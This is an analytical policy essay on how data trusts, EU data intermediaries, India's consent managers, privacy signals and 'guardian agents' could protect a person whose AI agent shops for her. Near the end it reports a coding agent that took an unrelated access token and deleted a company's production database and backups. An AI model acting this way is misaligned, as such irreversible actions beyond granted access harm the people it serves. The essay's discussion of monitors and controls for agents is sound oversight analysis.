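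A trustee owes the beneficiaries undivided loyalty, so it may charge a fee but not otherwise profit from the trust. A court can supervise the trustee and intervene on the beneficiaries' behalf. If a beneficiary sues, the trustee has to show that it acted loyally and prudently, which a certified provider under the AI AGENT Act does not have to do.

In a data trust, the members would usually be both settlors and beneficiaries. They would contribute their legal rights over their data, such as the right to see a company's records about them or have those records erased. The trustees would exercise these rights according to the trust's written terms. Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms, so that one might release health records for research, another might seek the highest payment, and a third might share as little as possible. A member who disliked her trust's decisions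 could move to another.

Like Khan and Pozen, they reject Balkin's proposal to treat companies as information fiduciaries because the companies would have a conflict of interest. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. Independent trustees would not have that conflict unless their trust depended on fees from data buyers.

### Does pooling create bargaining power?

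Individuals clearly have little power. Companies offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, and few people use the rights they have. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations said they had never received a request for access to personal data, although the right to make one had existed for more than fifteen years. Many replies to the researchers' own requests were incomplete, and some organisations released data only when asked a second time. A trustee who sent thousands of these requests would soon learn to recognise an incomplete answer.

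To bargain, though, the trust must be able to withhold something. It would need to give members' data to companies that accept its terms and withdraw the data from companies that don't. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports this only in part:

- The right to move data to another company covers only data that the person provided, and only if the company relies on consent or a contract to process it.
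- A company can often refuse to erase data if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping it.
- The right of access covers more data, but the company has a month to reply.

Delacroix and Lawrence discuss credit reference agencies, which tell lenders whether a person is likely to repay. They accept that the right to erasure is very limited there and that the right to move data doesn't apply at all. They suggest that a trust could use its members' right to information to make the agencies more transparent. That would be useful, but an agency has little reason to negotiate if it can keep the data even when the trustees object.

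A trust would have more bargaining power with insurers that do not yet have its members' data. If it had 50,000 members who each paid $1,800 a year for home insurance, it would represent $90 million in annual premiums. Some insurers would probably promise to delete unsuccessful applicants' details in exchange for a chance to quote for that much business. But this power comes from the members' spending, so an ordinary buying club could have it too. Delacroix and Lawrence call negotiating power a side effect of pooling rights, not a condition of their proposal.

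Insurers could also respond to missing information by assuming the worst and charging more. Members with no past claims would then save money by leaving the trust and showing insurers their records. The remaining members would look riskier on average, so the next quotes would be higher still.

Competition between trusts also makes bargaining harder. The freedom to leave gives members some control over their trustees, but it splits them into smaller groups. Ten trusts with 5,000 members each would have only $9 million in premiums apiece to bargain with, and competition law might limit how far they could negotiate together.

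### Can a trustee hold someone's data rights?

A legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded in 2019 that data cannot form the basis of a trust because it is not property in the sense that trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trusts hold rights, so it doesn't matter whether data is property. For example, a trustee who holds a bank account for someone holds a right to be paid by the bank. In a case involving the boxing promoter Don King, an English court accepted a trust even over contract rights that their owner could not transfer.

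Some rights are too personal to hold in trust, such as the right to vote or a dentist's licence to practise. Delacroix and Lawrence see no obvious public policy reason to treat data rights the same way. Their argument is convincing under trust law, but data protection law raises a separate problem.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person appoint a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for her. The body can also claim compensation for her if national law allows it. The article does not mention the rights to access, move or erase data, which a trust would use most. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that lawmakers would have to make these rights delegable. They think a member state could probably do so without breaching EU law, since companies would have the same obligations as before.

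People can already ask a solicitor to send an access request for them, so a trustee could do some of this work now. But companies would have a strong incentive to challenge the authority of a trust that sent 50,000 requests, and without a clear rule the trust might have to defend its authority to each company. California is more permissive, since its privacy law lets consumers appoint an authorised agent to request access or deletion.

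### What became of the pilots

The ODI ran three pilots with the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. The pilots ended in 2019 and covered data on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and parking and energy use in the London borough of Greenwich. They were mainly about sharing organisations' data, not pooling individuals' rights, and none set up a working legal trust.

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an "urban data trust" for a district full of sensors that it wanted to build on Toronto's waterfront. An independent body would have decided who could collect and use data from public places, but it too would not have been a legal trust. People walking through the district could not realistically have joined or left it, and critics objected that the company was designing its own overseer. Sidewalk Labs dropped the idea in 2019 after negotiations with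 the public agency responsible for the waterfront, and abandoned the district in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped found, came closer to their design. It funded pilots for patients' records at general practices, for families in a Scottish birth study and for residents of Brixham, a town in Devon. Trustees usually have weeks or months to deliberate about medical research and local planning, so success in these pilots would not show that trustees can decide quickly enough to represent someone whose AI agent is making a purchase.

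The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, commissioned a broader review, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*. It includes a 2021 survey of 45 people who were running data trusts and similar projects or working on related topics. The projects typically reported delivering four or five of the six core functions of a data trust. Many had built a platform for pooling data, with safeguards on its use, but found the role of the trustees difficult to put into practice.

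This is a serious gap, because its trustees distinguish a data trust from any other shared database. The respondents were generally optimistic about data trusts, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Two of the three projects the review examines in detail, Driver's Seat for ride-hailing drivers and MIDATA for health data, were cooperatives. A cooperative can give its members votes and a share of the income without using trust law, but its managers do not automatically owe each member a trustee's undivided loyalty.

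### Europe's neutral intermediaries

The EU tried to create a market for trustworthy go-betweens through its Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022. The Act regulates "data intermediation services", which connect people or companies that have data with others that want to use it. A provider must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity. It may not use the data for its own purposes, and the Act limits how far it can enrich or analyse the data. When it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interests. A provider can use an official EU label once the authority has confirmed that it complies with the Act.

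An intermediary's duty to act in people's best interests resembles a trustee's duty, but the rule that it must be a separate entity does not require it to have a separate owner. An insurance group could own an intermediary and receive its profits as a dividend, much like the brokers' arrangement that BaFin said it would treat as evasion. The group's other companies could not freely use the data, but the intermediary's managers would have a reason to favor their owner when they negotiated with insurers.

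The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that only 27 providers had registered by November 2025, against an EU forecast of 100 to 150. This is partly because governments were slow to appoint the authorities. The Commission began proceedings against 18 member states for the delay in May 2024, and eighteen months later six still had not told it who their authority was. Few potential customers know that these services exist, and the definitions are unclear. Some companies appear to have avoided the rules by claiming to serve a "closed group".

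Providers also told the Commission that they could not find a workable business model. The neutrality rules stop them from selling some of the analysis that customers would pay for. In one consultation, half the respondents said that having to set up a separate entity was especially burdensome, and a mid-sized company said that splitting off its service would add more than €1 million in overheads. Companies that want looser rules can be expected to complain, but the low number of registrations makes their complaints more believable. That number doesn't show that the neutrality rules were the main reason so few registered, since companies could hardly register in countries that had no authority to register with.

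### Making registration voluntary

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make registration voluntary and abolish the separate-entity requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Commission staff estimated that abolishing the separate-entity requirement would save €6 million a year and attract 21 to 36 more providers. Both estimates are based on 150 existing providers, but only 27 had registered. With 27 providers, the same assumptions give savings of about €1.1 million a year and four to six new providers.

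The EU's member governments have given similar reasons for the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), their compromise text from May, states that compulsory rules created unnecessary costs in an emerging market. Under a voluntary scheme, neutral providers could use the label to distinguish themselves, and could sell other services from the same company if they kept the two activities functionally separate. The text would also end the closed-group loophole and let governments fund intermediaries.

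European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) argues that companies could present themselves as trusted intermediaries without meeting meaningful neutrality requirements. Large companies could act as intermediaries themselves despite their conflicts of interest, and the label would be less valuable to small competitors. EDRi also objects to rewriting laws that have barely had time to work. The Commission's staff concede that the change could reduce oversight, transparency and users' trust, but they expect the effect to be limited while the market is small.

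A voluntary label could still be useful if the authorities examined applicants carefully, as BBBOnLine did with its privacy seals. Dropping the separate entity may do more harm, because an outsider can read a separate company's accounts and see who pays it, but can't easily check whether two teams in the same company share data. Letting intermediaries sell other services would give them an income, but also a reason to favour the customers who buy those services.

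The change is not yet law, so the existing rules still apply. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement. Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can start once Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee proposes stronger safeguards on transparency, security and secondary uses of data to preserve intermediaries' neutrality (JURI Committee, 2026).

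The Data Governance Act's rules may not cover shopping agents, because they are meant for services that exist to arrange data sharing. An agent that sends someone's details to twenty insurers does so to buy her a policy.

### Standing terms for an insurance renewal

Delacroix and Lawrence expect data trusts to need access to members' data within milliseconds, through software and with no human involved. Trustees who meet once a month clearly can't work at that speed. They can, however, write standing terms for agents to follow in every transaction. For home insurance, the terms might be:

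1. In the first round, the agent may tell each insurer the rebuilding cost, the ZIP code, the age of the roof, the type of alarm and the number of past claims. It may not send the member's name, street address or any details of a claim.
2. The three insurers with the cheapest provisional quotes then receive whatever they need for a firm quote, including the full claims history.
3. Before it receives anything, each insurer must sign an agreement to use the information only for this quote and to delete it within 30 days if it does not win the business.
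4. If an insurer asks for anything else, the agent must refuse or refer the request to the trust's staff.

Under these terms, all twenty insurers would know that the woman had made a claim, but seventeen of them would never learn that it was for a burst pipe, or exactly where she lives. The winning insurer has to receive the full history before she buys, because it might otherwise refuse to pay a later claim. The fourth term would also stop the agent from passing on the plumber's invoice. Trustees who had seen thousands of renewals might foresee that risk even if she did not.

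Difficulties start when a request doesn't fit the terms. Suppose one of the three finalists wants a photograph of the pipework, but the trustees don't meet for three weeks and her policy expires on Friday. If the agent refuses, she may lose the best offer. The trust could employ staff to decide such cases between meetings. With 50,000 members who each renew once a year, it would handle about 137 renewals a day. If 5% raised an unexpected question, the staff would make about seven decisions a day, which is manageable, and an answer within a few hours would be soon enough.

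It would not work for everyday shopping. If each member's agent made ten purchases a week, the same 5% would produce 25,000 weekly questions, many about purchases worth a few dollars. The trust would have to let software decide or refuse nearly all of them. A trustee can be independent and accountable, but it can handle small, fast purchases only through rules it wrote earlier.

The terms also cover only her data, so they would not prevent the agent from buying the $1,790 policy that excludes burst pipes. The trustees could add a term on minimum cover, but they would then be choosing insurance as well as protecting information, and would need to know much more about insurance.

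To enforce its terms, the trust could keep the members' records on its own server and release each item only when the terms allow it. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a similar arrangement, in which people keep their data in a personal store and give trustees the power to manage it. But Muse and Dots can read a user's email, so they could find the plumber's invoice there without asking the trust. To prevent this, the user would have to restrict her agent's access to her inbox, which would also make the agent less useful for everything else.

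Once an insurer has the data, the trust can't see whether the insurer deletes it. The trust could give each insurer a different contact address for the same member, so that any later advertising sent to one of those addresses would show which insurer had kept or sold her details. This would not detect an insurer that used her old claims history to set next year's price.

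## Can consent managers say yes or no for an absent person?

Unlike a data trust, a consent manager leaves the decision about the burst-pipe claim with the woman. It records her permission or refusal and delivers it to companies in a form they can check. That helps if she is there to answer, but it may do little for her while she is at work and her agent is dealing with twenty insurers.

India has two systems of this kind. Account aggregators have passed financial records between companies since 2021. The data protection rules of 2025 extend the idea to all kinds of personal data. Companies have been able to apply for registration as consent managers only since November 2026.

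### How an account aggregator works

An account aggregator is a company licensed by India's central bank to fetch a customer's records from one financial institution and pass them to another. Seventeen companies hold licences, and joining is voluntary for consumers, according to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*. The typical customer is applying for a loan:

1. The lender sends a request stating which records it wants, why, and for how long.
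2. The aggregator checks the customer's identity and shows her the request, which she approves or rejects.
3. If she approves, the aggregator creates and signs a consent record. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) requires it to identify the customer, the information, the purpose, the recipients and the expiry date.
4. Her bank checks the record, then signs and encrypts the data and sends it in real time.
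5. The aggregator forwards the encrypted file to the lender, which holds the key. The aggregator can't read the file and may not keep it.

She can later revoke all or part of her consent. The bank trusts the aggregator to have checked that she agreed and does not ask her itself, according to the *FAQ* of Sahamati, the industry alliance that coordinates the system.

An aggregator can fetch insurance policies, so a similar woman in India could use it to send her current policy to other insurers. But each insurer would normally send its own request, so she could have twenty screens to approve. The central bank also forbids aggregators to support transactions, so hers could not buy the new policy. And it would have no control over the plumber's invoice in her email, which is not a financial record.

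### What the numbers show

The system had passed 500 million fulfilled consents by 2 September 2026, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). In the financial year that ended in March, lenders used it for 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees, or 8.4% of lending to individuals and small businesses by value. It is clearly useful to lenders, and presumably to many borrowers who would otherwise have to collect bank statements.

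Most consent requests are not fulfilled. The June issue of Sahamati's newsletter *Varta* (2026) reports a total of 1,972 million consents raised and 493 million fulfilled, or 25%. The newsletter does not explain the gap, and requests can fail for many reasons other than refusal, so these figures don't show how often Indians refuse.

MoneyOne, which sells software for the system, tells lenders that customers drop out when a one-time password never arrives, they enter the wrong phone number, or their bank's system is down. Sahamati's *FIPs Grievance Composition (Workflow)* lists complaints about accounts that the system could not find or link and data that it could not fetch. In a 2023 case study by Sahamati, searches for customers' accounts at one bank succeeded between 0% and 77% of the time, depending on the aggregator. After repairs, the rate was 100% for every aggregator. Someone who succeeds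 on the third try might also add three requests to the total but only one fulfilled consent.

The number of refusals would be worth knowing. If people almost never refuse requests they have seen, either the requests are reasonable or people approve whatever appears on the screen. The new rules will require consent managers to record refusals, so someone could eventually count them.

*Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* reports a late 2023 survey of about 2,000 smartphone users by CGAP, a research organisation that works on financial inclusion. In the survey, 12% knew of account aggregators by name or description. Among people unwilling to use one, 73% said they were uncomfortable with a third party. This is a problem for a service meant to be a trustworthy third party, although few of them can have used one.

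CGAP (2025) reported that a year later, awareness had risen to 30% among people who had not used the system for a loan. It was 35% among men and 25% among women, and people without upper secondary education were about half as likely to have heard of the system as those with it. People can also know of a service without understanding what they have agreed to. Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of State Bank of India, complained that most customers sign up without reading the details, according to Outlook Business' *SBI MD Flags Concerns on Account Aggregator's Single Consent Mechanism* (2025). His bank is one of the system's most active users, so he had little reason to disparage it. In its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025), Sahamati welcomed his remarks and promised to discuss additional guardrails.

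### Lenders pay for each fetch

The companies that receive the data pay for it through the aggregators. Mazer (2026), in *Who Pays for What?*, describes India as a market where participants negotiate prices privately. Sahamati's FAQ now describes a common fee schedule for deposit accounts, with a charge for each successful fetch from each account.

An aggregator paid in this way earns nothing from a refusal. At one rupee a fetch, checking a borrower's account once earns one rupee, while checking it monthly over a three-year loan earns 36. The aggregator therefore gains from consents that are broad, long and frequently used, even if a short one would serve the customer better. The central bank requires each aggregator to publish its pricing guidelines, but publishing them doesn't change the incentive.

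The fees also affect which services exist. An aggregator's representative told Mazer that one rupee per data fetch is fine for lenders but ruins apps that help people manage their own money, because those apps fetch often and earn little. Pricing built around lenders' needs can thus price out the services that work most directly for the customer.

Aggregators have also had little money to spend on protecting anyone. Singh (2023), in *How Price Wars Hurt Account Aggregators*, called the business model broken and noted that two of India's largest conglomerates had given up their licences. Sahamati's *Committee on Pricing for Financial Information Providers (FIPs)* (2023) concluded that fetches costing almost nothing had put data users' incentives out of line with those of the banks that supply the data, but nobody set up a committee to examine customers' incentives.

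In April 2026 Sahamati raised 500 million rupees from more than 30 financial companies (Sahamati's *Varta*, April 2026). In June the central bank recognised it as the system's self-regulatory body. Sahamati writes guidelines on what counts as fair use of customers' data, so the companies that want the data are now funding the body that sets those limits. The central bank still licenses aggregators and can inspect them at any time, which is a considerable safeguard. But it is a financial regulator, and a lender can lawfully request more data than the customer would want to give.

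### The 2025 rules

Consent managers will work in a similar way for hospitals, shops, telephone companies and anyone else who uses personal data. Indian law calls the organisations that use the data "data fiduciaries", but the name is misleading, because they do not have to put the person's interests before their own. A consent manager, however, must act "in a fiduciary capacity" towards her. Its obligations are in DPDP Wiki's *First Schedule*, which reproduces the official text. Most of these obligations address a problem that earlier certifiers and intermediaries had, but each leaves a question unresolved.

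| A consent manager must | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Act in a fiduciary capacity towards the person | What loyalty means for a service that makes no choices |
| Avoid conflicts of interest with companies that use data, including through its own directors and managers | Whether those companies may pay its fees |
| Be unable to read the data it passes on | How anyone notices a file that contains more than the person agreed to |
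| Record consents given, denied and withdrawn, keep the records for at least seven years and let her see them | Who checks the records if she doesn't |
| Perform its obligations itself, with no subcontractors | Whether renting an AI model from another company counts as subcontracting |
| Name its managers and every shareholder with more than 2% | How large a share a bank or insurer may own |
| Obtain approval before control of the company changes | How strict the regulator will be |

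An applicant must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, a little over $200,000. It must write the rules on conflicts of interest into its founding documents and may not change them without the regulator's approval. These requirements are stricter than the EU's scheme for data intermediaries, which allows an intermediary that is a separate company to belong to an insurance group.

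The schedule's largest gap is that it doesn't specify who should pay the consent manager, even though the regulator must be satisfied that an applicant's earning prospects are adequate. The detailed rule on conflicts covers directors and managers with financial ties to data users. A general duty to avoid conflicts might stop the company itself from relying on data users' fees, but account aggregators already do this, and new applicants will probably expect to do the same.

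Fiduciary duty could still matter for a service that doesn't decide whether to consent. A consent manager chooses how to word a request, which button is larger, and whether to warn the user that a lender wants three years of statements when others ask for six months. It could give that warning without reading the statements, because the request shows how many years the lender wants. A court that took the duty seriously might require such a warning.

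No functioning regulator enforces the duty yet. The Data Protection Board of India is supposed to examine applicants for registration, publish the standards their platforms must meet and, as DSCI's *FAQs on Data Protection Board* notes, suspend or cancel the registration of consent managers that break the rules. The government formally established the Board in November 2025 and invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, according to DPDP Wiki. Registration opened on 13 November, and Verma (2026) asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was ready. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) quoted an official as saying that the appointments had not been final on 14 November.

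The delay may be harmless, since people's rights and the Board's powers to investigate and fine don't take effect until 13 May 2027, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). But new members would have little time to examine the first applicants carefully. They will also serve two-year terms that the government can renew, and the government is itself one of the largest users of personal data in India.

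### Carrying a decision and making one

German law distinguishes a messenger, who delivers someone else's decision, from a representative, who makes a decision that binds someone else. Account aggregators and consent managers are messengers. Even Pitkin's delegate does more than they do, because she must work out how a person's wishes apply to a case that person never mentioned. The First Schedule requires a consent manager to "enable" a person to give consent, but does not empower the company to give consent for her.

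This makes sense because a company that could say yes on people's behalf, and earned a fee each time it did, would be far more dangerous than one that only delivers their answers. Delivering answers also doesn't require working out what a person's real interests are. But the consent manager can do nothing until she decides, so it doesn't help when she is absent. If she is too busy to look at twenty requests, it can only keep them waiting or let them expire.

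India's system partly avoids this by letting one approval cover many fetches. By September, 500 million consents had led to more than 6 billion fetches, or about 12 per consent. Some consents covered several accounts at once, but much of the data clearly moves under permissions that people gave weeks or months earlier.

Lenders like such standing consents. FinBox, which sells software to lenders, advises them to ask for two permissions when a borrower applies, one to assess the loan and another to monitor her accounts and help with collection until she has repaid it. The April issue of *Varta* reports that the second kind helped one lender collect after automatic payments bounced. The lender's next attempt used to succeed 5% of the time, but with standing access to borrowers' accounts it succeeded 35% of the time, presumably because the lender could see when there was money to take.

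This may suit a borrower who wants to avoid late fees, but it may also empty her account on payday, before she has paid the rent. A representative would want to know which outcome was likely, and might agree to the monitoring only if the lender left her enough to live on. The aggregator has no authority to ask for that. It can show her when the consent expires and give her a button to revoke it, but a person who needs a loan is in a poor position to argue about either.

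### Does consent count if software gives it?

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Indian law requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, with a clear affirmative act. The EU's GDPR sets a very similar standard. Neither law was written with AI agents in mind, and whether a consent manager can say yes or no for an absent person depends on how much the software decides.

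Standing consent can probably pass the test if it is narrow. For example, "My bank may show this lender my balance once a month until I repay this loan" specifies the data, recipient, purpose and end date. Sahamati (2026) tells companies to ask for a separate consent for each purpose, which makes this easier. A clause that also covered marketing or the sale of other products would be much harder to defend.

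Consent worded as "My agent may give insurers whatever they need" would very likely be invalid. The Gazette of India's *DPDP Rules 2025* (2025) requires the company to give notice that itemises the data and states the specific purpose. Under the GDPR, a person must at least know who will use her data and why. When the woman leaves for work, she doesn't know which twenty insurers her agent will find or what they will ask. She could approve a list of insurers and a list of facts in advance, much as she approves a price cap in a payment mandate. Her agent would then deliver a decision she had already made, and under the GDPR's preamble, choosing technical settings can be a way of consenting.

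Consent is harder to defend when the agent judges whether a request is acceptable. The agent may have read the notice, but the law requires that the person be informed. Courts often treat what a human agent knows as known to the client, but software is not an agent in law, so that rule doesn't clearly apply. A program's click is also weak evidence of the wishes of someone who never heard of the request. In the *Planet49* case of 2019, the EU's Court of Justice refused to accept a box that a website had ticked in advance as consent, because the court could not tell whether the user had noticed it. An agent that ticks boxes for a user raises the same doubt, although the user did at least choose the agent.

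The best argument for letting an agent consent is that people rarely give meaningful consent themselves. An agent that reads every notice and applies a person's stated preferences may well follow her wishes more closely than she would by repeatedly clicking "accept", and that is a reason to change the law. But a company relying on consent usually has to prove it, and few would want that proof to depend on another company's language model.

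In India, the Act lets a person nominate another individual to exercise her data rights, but only if she dies or becomes incapacitated, so the nominee cannot act for her just because she is at work. Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) describes nomination more broadly, as helpful in cases of illness or other limitations. Sahamati has begun to look at the question of consent for an absent person, and its *A Framework For AI Agents in Account Aggregator Ecosystem* invites comments on a draft about agents that act on consumers' financial data.

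Consent must also be freely given. Sahamati's chief executive has proposed that lenders waive processing fees or promise a decision within 24 hours for applicants who share data through an aggregator, according to Outlook Business' *Targeted Incentives Could Bolster Account Aggregator to UPI Levels*. A small discount seems harmless, but if sharing data this way became the only practical way to get a loan, only people who didn't need the money could refuse.

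Much of the insurance renewal might not depend on consent. Under the GDPR, an insurer can use ordinary personal data that it needs to prepare a quote the customer requested. Indian law lets a company use data that a person has volunteered for a stated purpose, unless she objects. If the woman's agent sends her claims history directly to the insurers, they may have a legal basis for using it without a consent manager.

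### When the website pays

Europeans already use consent services dozens of times a week. Most cookie banners come from companies called consent management platforms. Websites pay them to ask visitors for permission, record the answers and pass those answers to advertising firms. Websites that show ads earn more when visitors accept, and some platforms sell tools that compare banner designs by how many visitors accept.

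*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 British sites that used the five most popular consent platforms. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from EU law, which included making refusal as easy as acceptance. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the effect was large.

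Some platforms did not even pass on the visitor's choice correctly. Matte, Bielova and Santos tested 560 European sites in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020) and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. On 27 sites, the software recorded a yes after the visitor had said no. The visitor would never see that record, and every advertising firm that received it could claim to have permission.

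Many of these platforms record a person's choices as a string of characters, using a format designed by IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's association. The Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in 2022. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice held that the string can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for it with the companies that use the format, though IAB Europe is not automatically responsible for what advertisers do with the data afterwards. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds but largely agreed with its substance and kept the fine. By the same reasoning, an organisation that designed a consent record for AI agents might share responsibility for how companies use it.

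Indian regulators have tried to prevent manipulative screens in advance. Technical standards issued in April 2026 set requirements for parts of the aggregators' consent screens, and companies had until 31 October to comply. Germany has focused instead on the incentive to manipulate, and since April 2025 it has officially recognised consent services that have no economic interest in whether people say yes. Such a service remembers the choice a user makes on a site and repeats it on later visits. But websites don't have to cooperate, and those that profit from badly designed banners have little reason to.

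### Signals that only refuse

California's approach is more useful to someone who isn't watching. A company there may generally sell an adult's personal data until she objects, and she can object through her browser. When she turns on the Global Privacy Control, the browser adds a signal to every request it sends, and companies covered by the law must treat that signal as an instruction not to sell or share her data. She decides once, and the browser automatically repeats her objection thousands of times, including to companies she has never heard of.

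In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid the state $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal. From January 2027, browser makers will have to include a setting that sends it, so people will no longer need a special browser or extension.

Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* mentions Permission Slip, an authorised agent that the organisation runs and Californians can appoint. A user picks companies from a list, and Permission Slip asks them to stop selling her data or to delete it. Consumer Reports doesn't depend on fees from the companies that receive these requests, so it has no financial reason to send fewer of them. The law also bars authorised agents from using what they learn about a user for anything except handling her requests and preventing fraud.

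The main weakness of consent managers is that they depend on the recipient's cooperation. When an agent files a deletion request, the company may ask the user to verify her identity or confirm that she appointed the agent, so she has to act herself. Some companies have demanded this where the law doesn't allow it. In 2025, Honda agreed to pay $632,500 over several privacy violations, including making customers confirm directly that they had authorised an agent to opt them out. California now handles deletion requests to data brokers, companies that trade in the data of people they have no dealings with. Since January 2026, residents have been able to file a single deletion request with the state, and brokers had to begin acting on these requests in August.

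These tools work partly because they only refuse consent. Unlike consent, a refusal doesn't have to be informed or specific, and the GDPR expressly lets people object by automated means in some situations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further by requiring most websites to accept both refusals and consents from a user's browser. A mistaken refusal also does less harm, since it loses an advertiser a little money, whereas a mistaken approval gives the advertiser data that the user can't take back.

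The signal would not have protected the woman from the twenty insurers, because it covers the sale and sharing of data, not a company's own use of data to set a price. But a consent manager could apply the same principle to requests. She might tell it once to refuse anything beyond the usual list for a home insurance quote, and to hold everything else until her lunch break. It would reject a demand for her emails within milliseconds, without indicating that she had read it. Her policy runs out at the end of the month, so a few hours' delay would do her no harm unless she had left the renewal until the last day.

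## Can one AI agent guard a person against the errors and bias of another?

A consent manager can refuse a demand for the woman's emails because she has told it to, but it can't warn her that the insurance policy her agent is about to buy excludes burst pipes. Somebody would have to read the policy in the few seconds before the agent pays, which no human can do.

One AI agent could guard a person against the errors and bias of another. Gartner (2025), a firm that sells technology research and advice, uses the term "guardian agents" for AI tools that supervise other AI tools, and describes three types. Reviewers check an AI system's output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track its actions so that a person or another system can follow up. Protectors change or block its actions and permissions while it works, so only a protector could stop the insurance purchase.

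### Whom today's guardians protect

The customers for these products are mostly companies that run agents. Gartner addresses its advice to chief information officers, and in a poll it ran in May 2025, 52% of 125 respondents said their agents did or would do mainly internal work, such as IT and accounting. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents Microsoft's latest tools as a way for organisations to contain the risk from agents. Microsoft (2026) had already announced tools that let a company find the open-source agent OpenClaw on its employees' computers and block common ways of running it. If the woman ran her own agent on a work laptop, she might well encounter a guardian agent, but it would be protecting her employer.

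The insurer might have a guardian agent too. It could help the customer by stopping the sales agent from promising cover that the policy doesn't include, but it could also stop the sales agent from offering her a discount that the insurer considers too large.

The market for guardian agents is young. Gartner's February 2026 guide describes deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", according to an article in The Hacker News by Orchid Security, which sells in this market. Gartner predicts that guardian agents will make up 10% to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. It also claims that companies now spend less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardians and will spend 5% to 7% by 2028, according to IT Brew, which credits Gartner with coining the term "guardian agent". Gartner sells advice to the companies it expects to buy these products, so it gains if they take the category seriously.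 Its forecasts are also about spending, which can be high even if guardians prevent little harm.

### From proposal to payment

Suppose a consumer association offered the woman a guardian for her insurance renewal. It might work like this:

1. Her agent proposes to pay $1,790 for a policy. The guardian intercepts the proposal before any money moves, along with her instructions, her old policy and the other quotes.
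2. Ordinary code checks the proposal against fixed rules, such as her $1,800 cap and a list of licensed insurers. Trading firms run similar checks on orders before sending them to an exchange.
3. If the proposal passes, an AI model reads the new policy and judges whether the cover is at least as good as before.
4. The guardian allows the payment, blocks it, changes it or refers it to a person.
5. It logs the proposal, its decision and its reason.

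A guardian that checked only payments would act too late to protect her data, because twenty insurers would already have her claims history. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places checks throughout an agent's work. Filters on what the agent reads might catch a command hidden in an insurer's message. Other software tests the agent's plan against its constraints, permission gates control its actions, and the agent asks for human confirmation when its confidence drops. In the renewal, a gate on outgoing messages could remove the plumber's invoice from a message and send the rest.

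How well a guardian agent can protect someone depends on where it is placed. Orchid Security's article describes several options. A gateway routes an agent's traffic through one checkpoint but can't monitor traffic that bypasses it. A module inside the agent's own platform can act quickly but covers only that platform. A separate oversight platform collects logs from many places, but many such platforms are better at monitoring than intervening.

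Companies can choose among these because they control their own systems, but the woman doesn't control her provider's. If the provider runs her agent on its own servers, a consumer association's guardian can see the agent's messages only if the provider lets it. The association could instead work with the firm that holds her card details, which already checks payments against her limits under AP2. The guardian could then refuse a payment, but it would never see the nineteen losing quotes. A legal right to connect a guardian of one's choice would solve this. The AI AGENT Act would create a similar right for users to bring their own agent to a large platform.

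Microsoft's new tools can restrict an agent without shutting it down. According to Bishop's *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (2026), they assess the risk each agent poses and can stop it from making changes, require a human to step in, or shut it down. Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an expense-approval agent that starts doing things that don't fit its task. The guardian can let the agent keep reading files but block it from making any changes. Similarly, the woman's agent could keep collecting quotes while a payment waited for her approval.

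But these tools look for security problems. They calculate risk from signals about identity, permissions, data, networks and the computing environment. An agent that uses a valid card to buy a poor policy from a licensed insurer would look normal by all of these signals.

### Rules and judgement

Preventing some of the worst accidents requires no judgement. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes one at PocketOS, a software company that serves car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. To fix the problem, the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. This destroyed the company's production database and its backups. The storage service could have prevented the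 loss by enforcing a rule that no agent may delete stored data without a person's confirmation. The account comes from IBM, which sells software for governing AI, but enforcing this rule doesn't require such software.

The insurance renewal needs both kinds of check.

| What goes wrong | Can a fixed rule catch it? | Can a model's judgement catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $1,850 | Yes | Yes, but less reliably than the rule |
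| It buys from an unlicensed insurer | Yes, with an up-to-date list | Sometimes, from warning signs |
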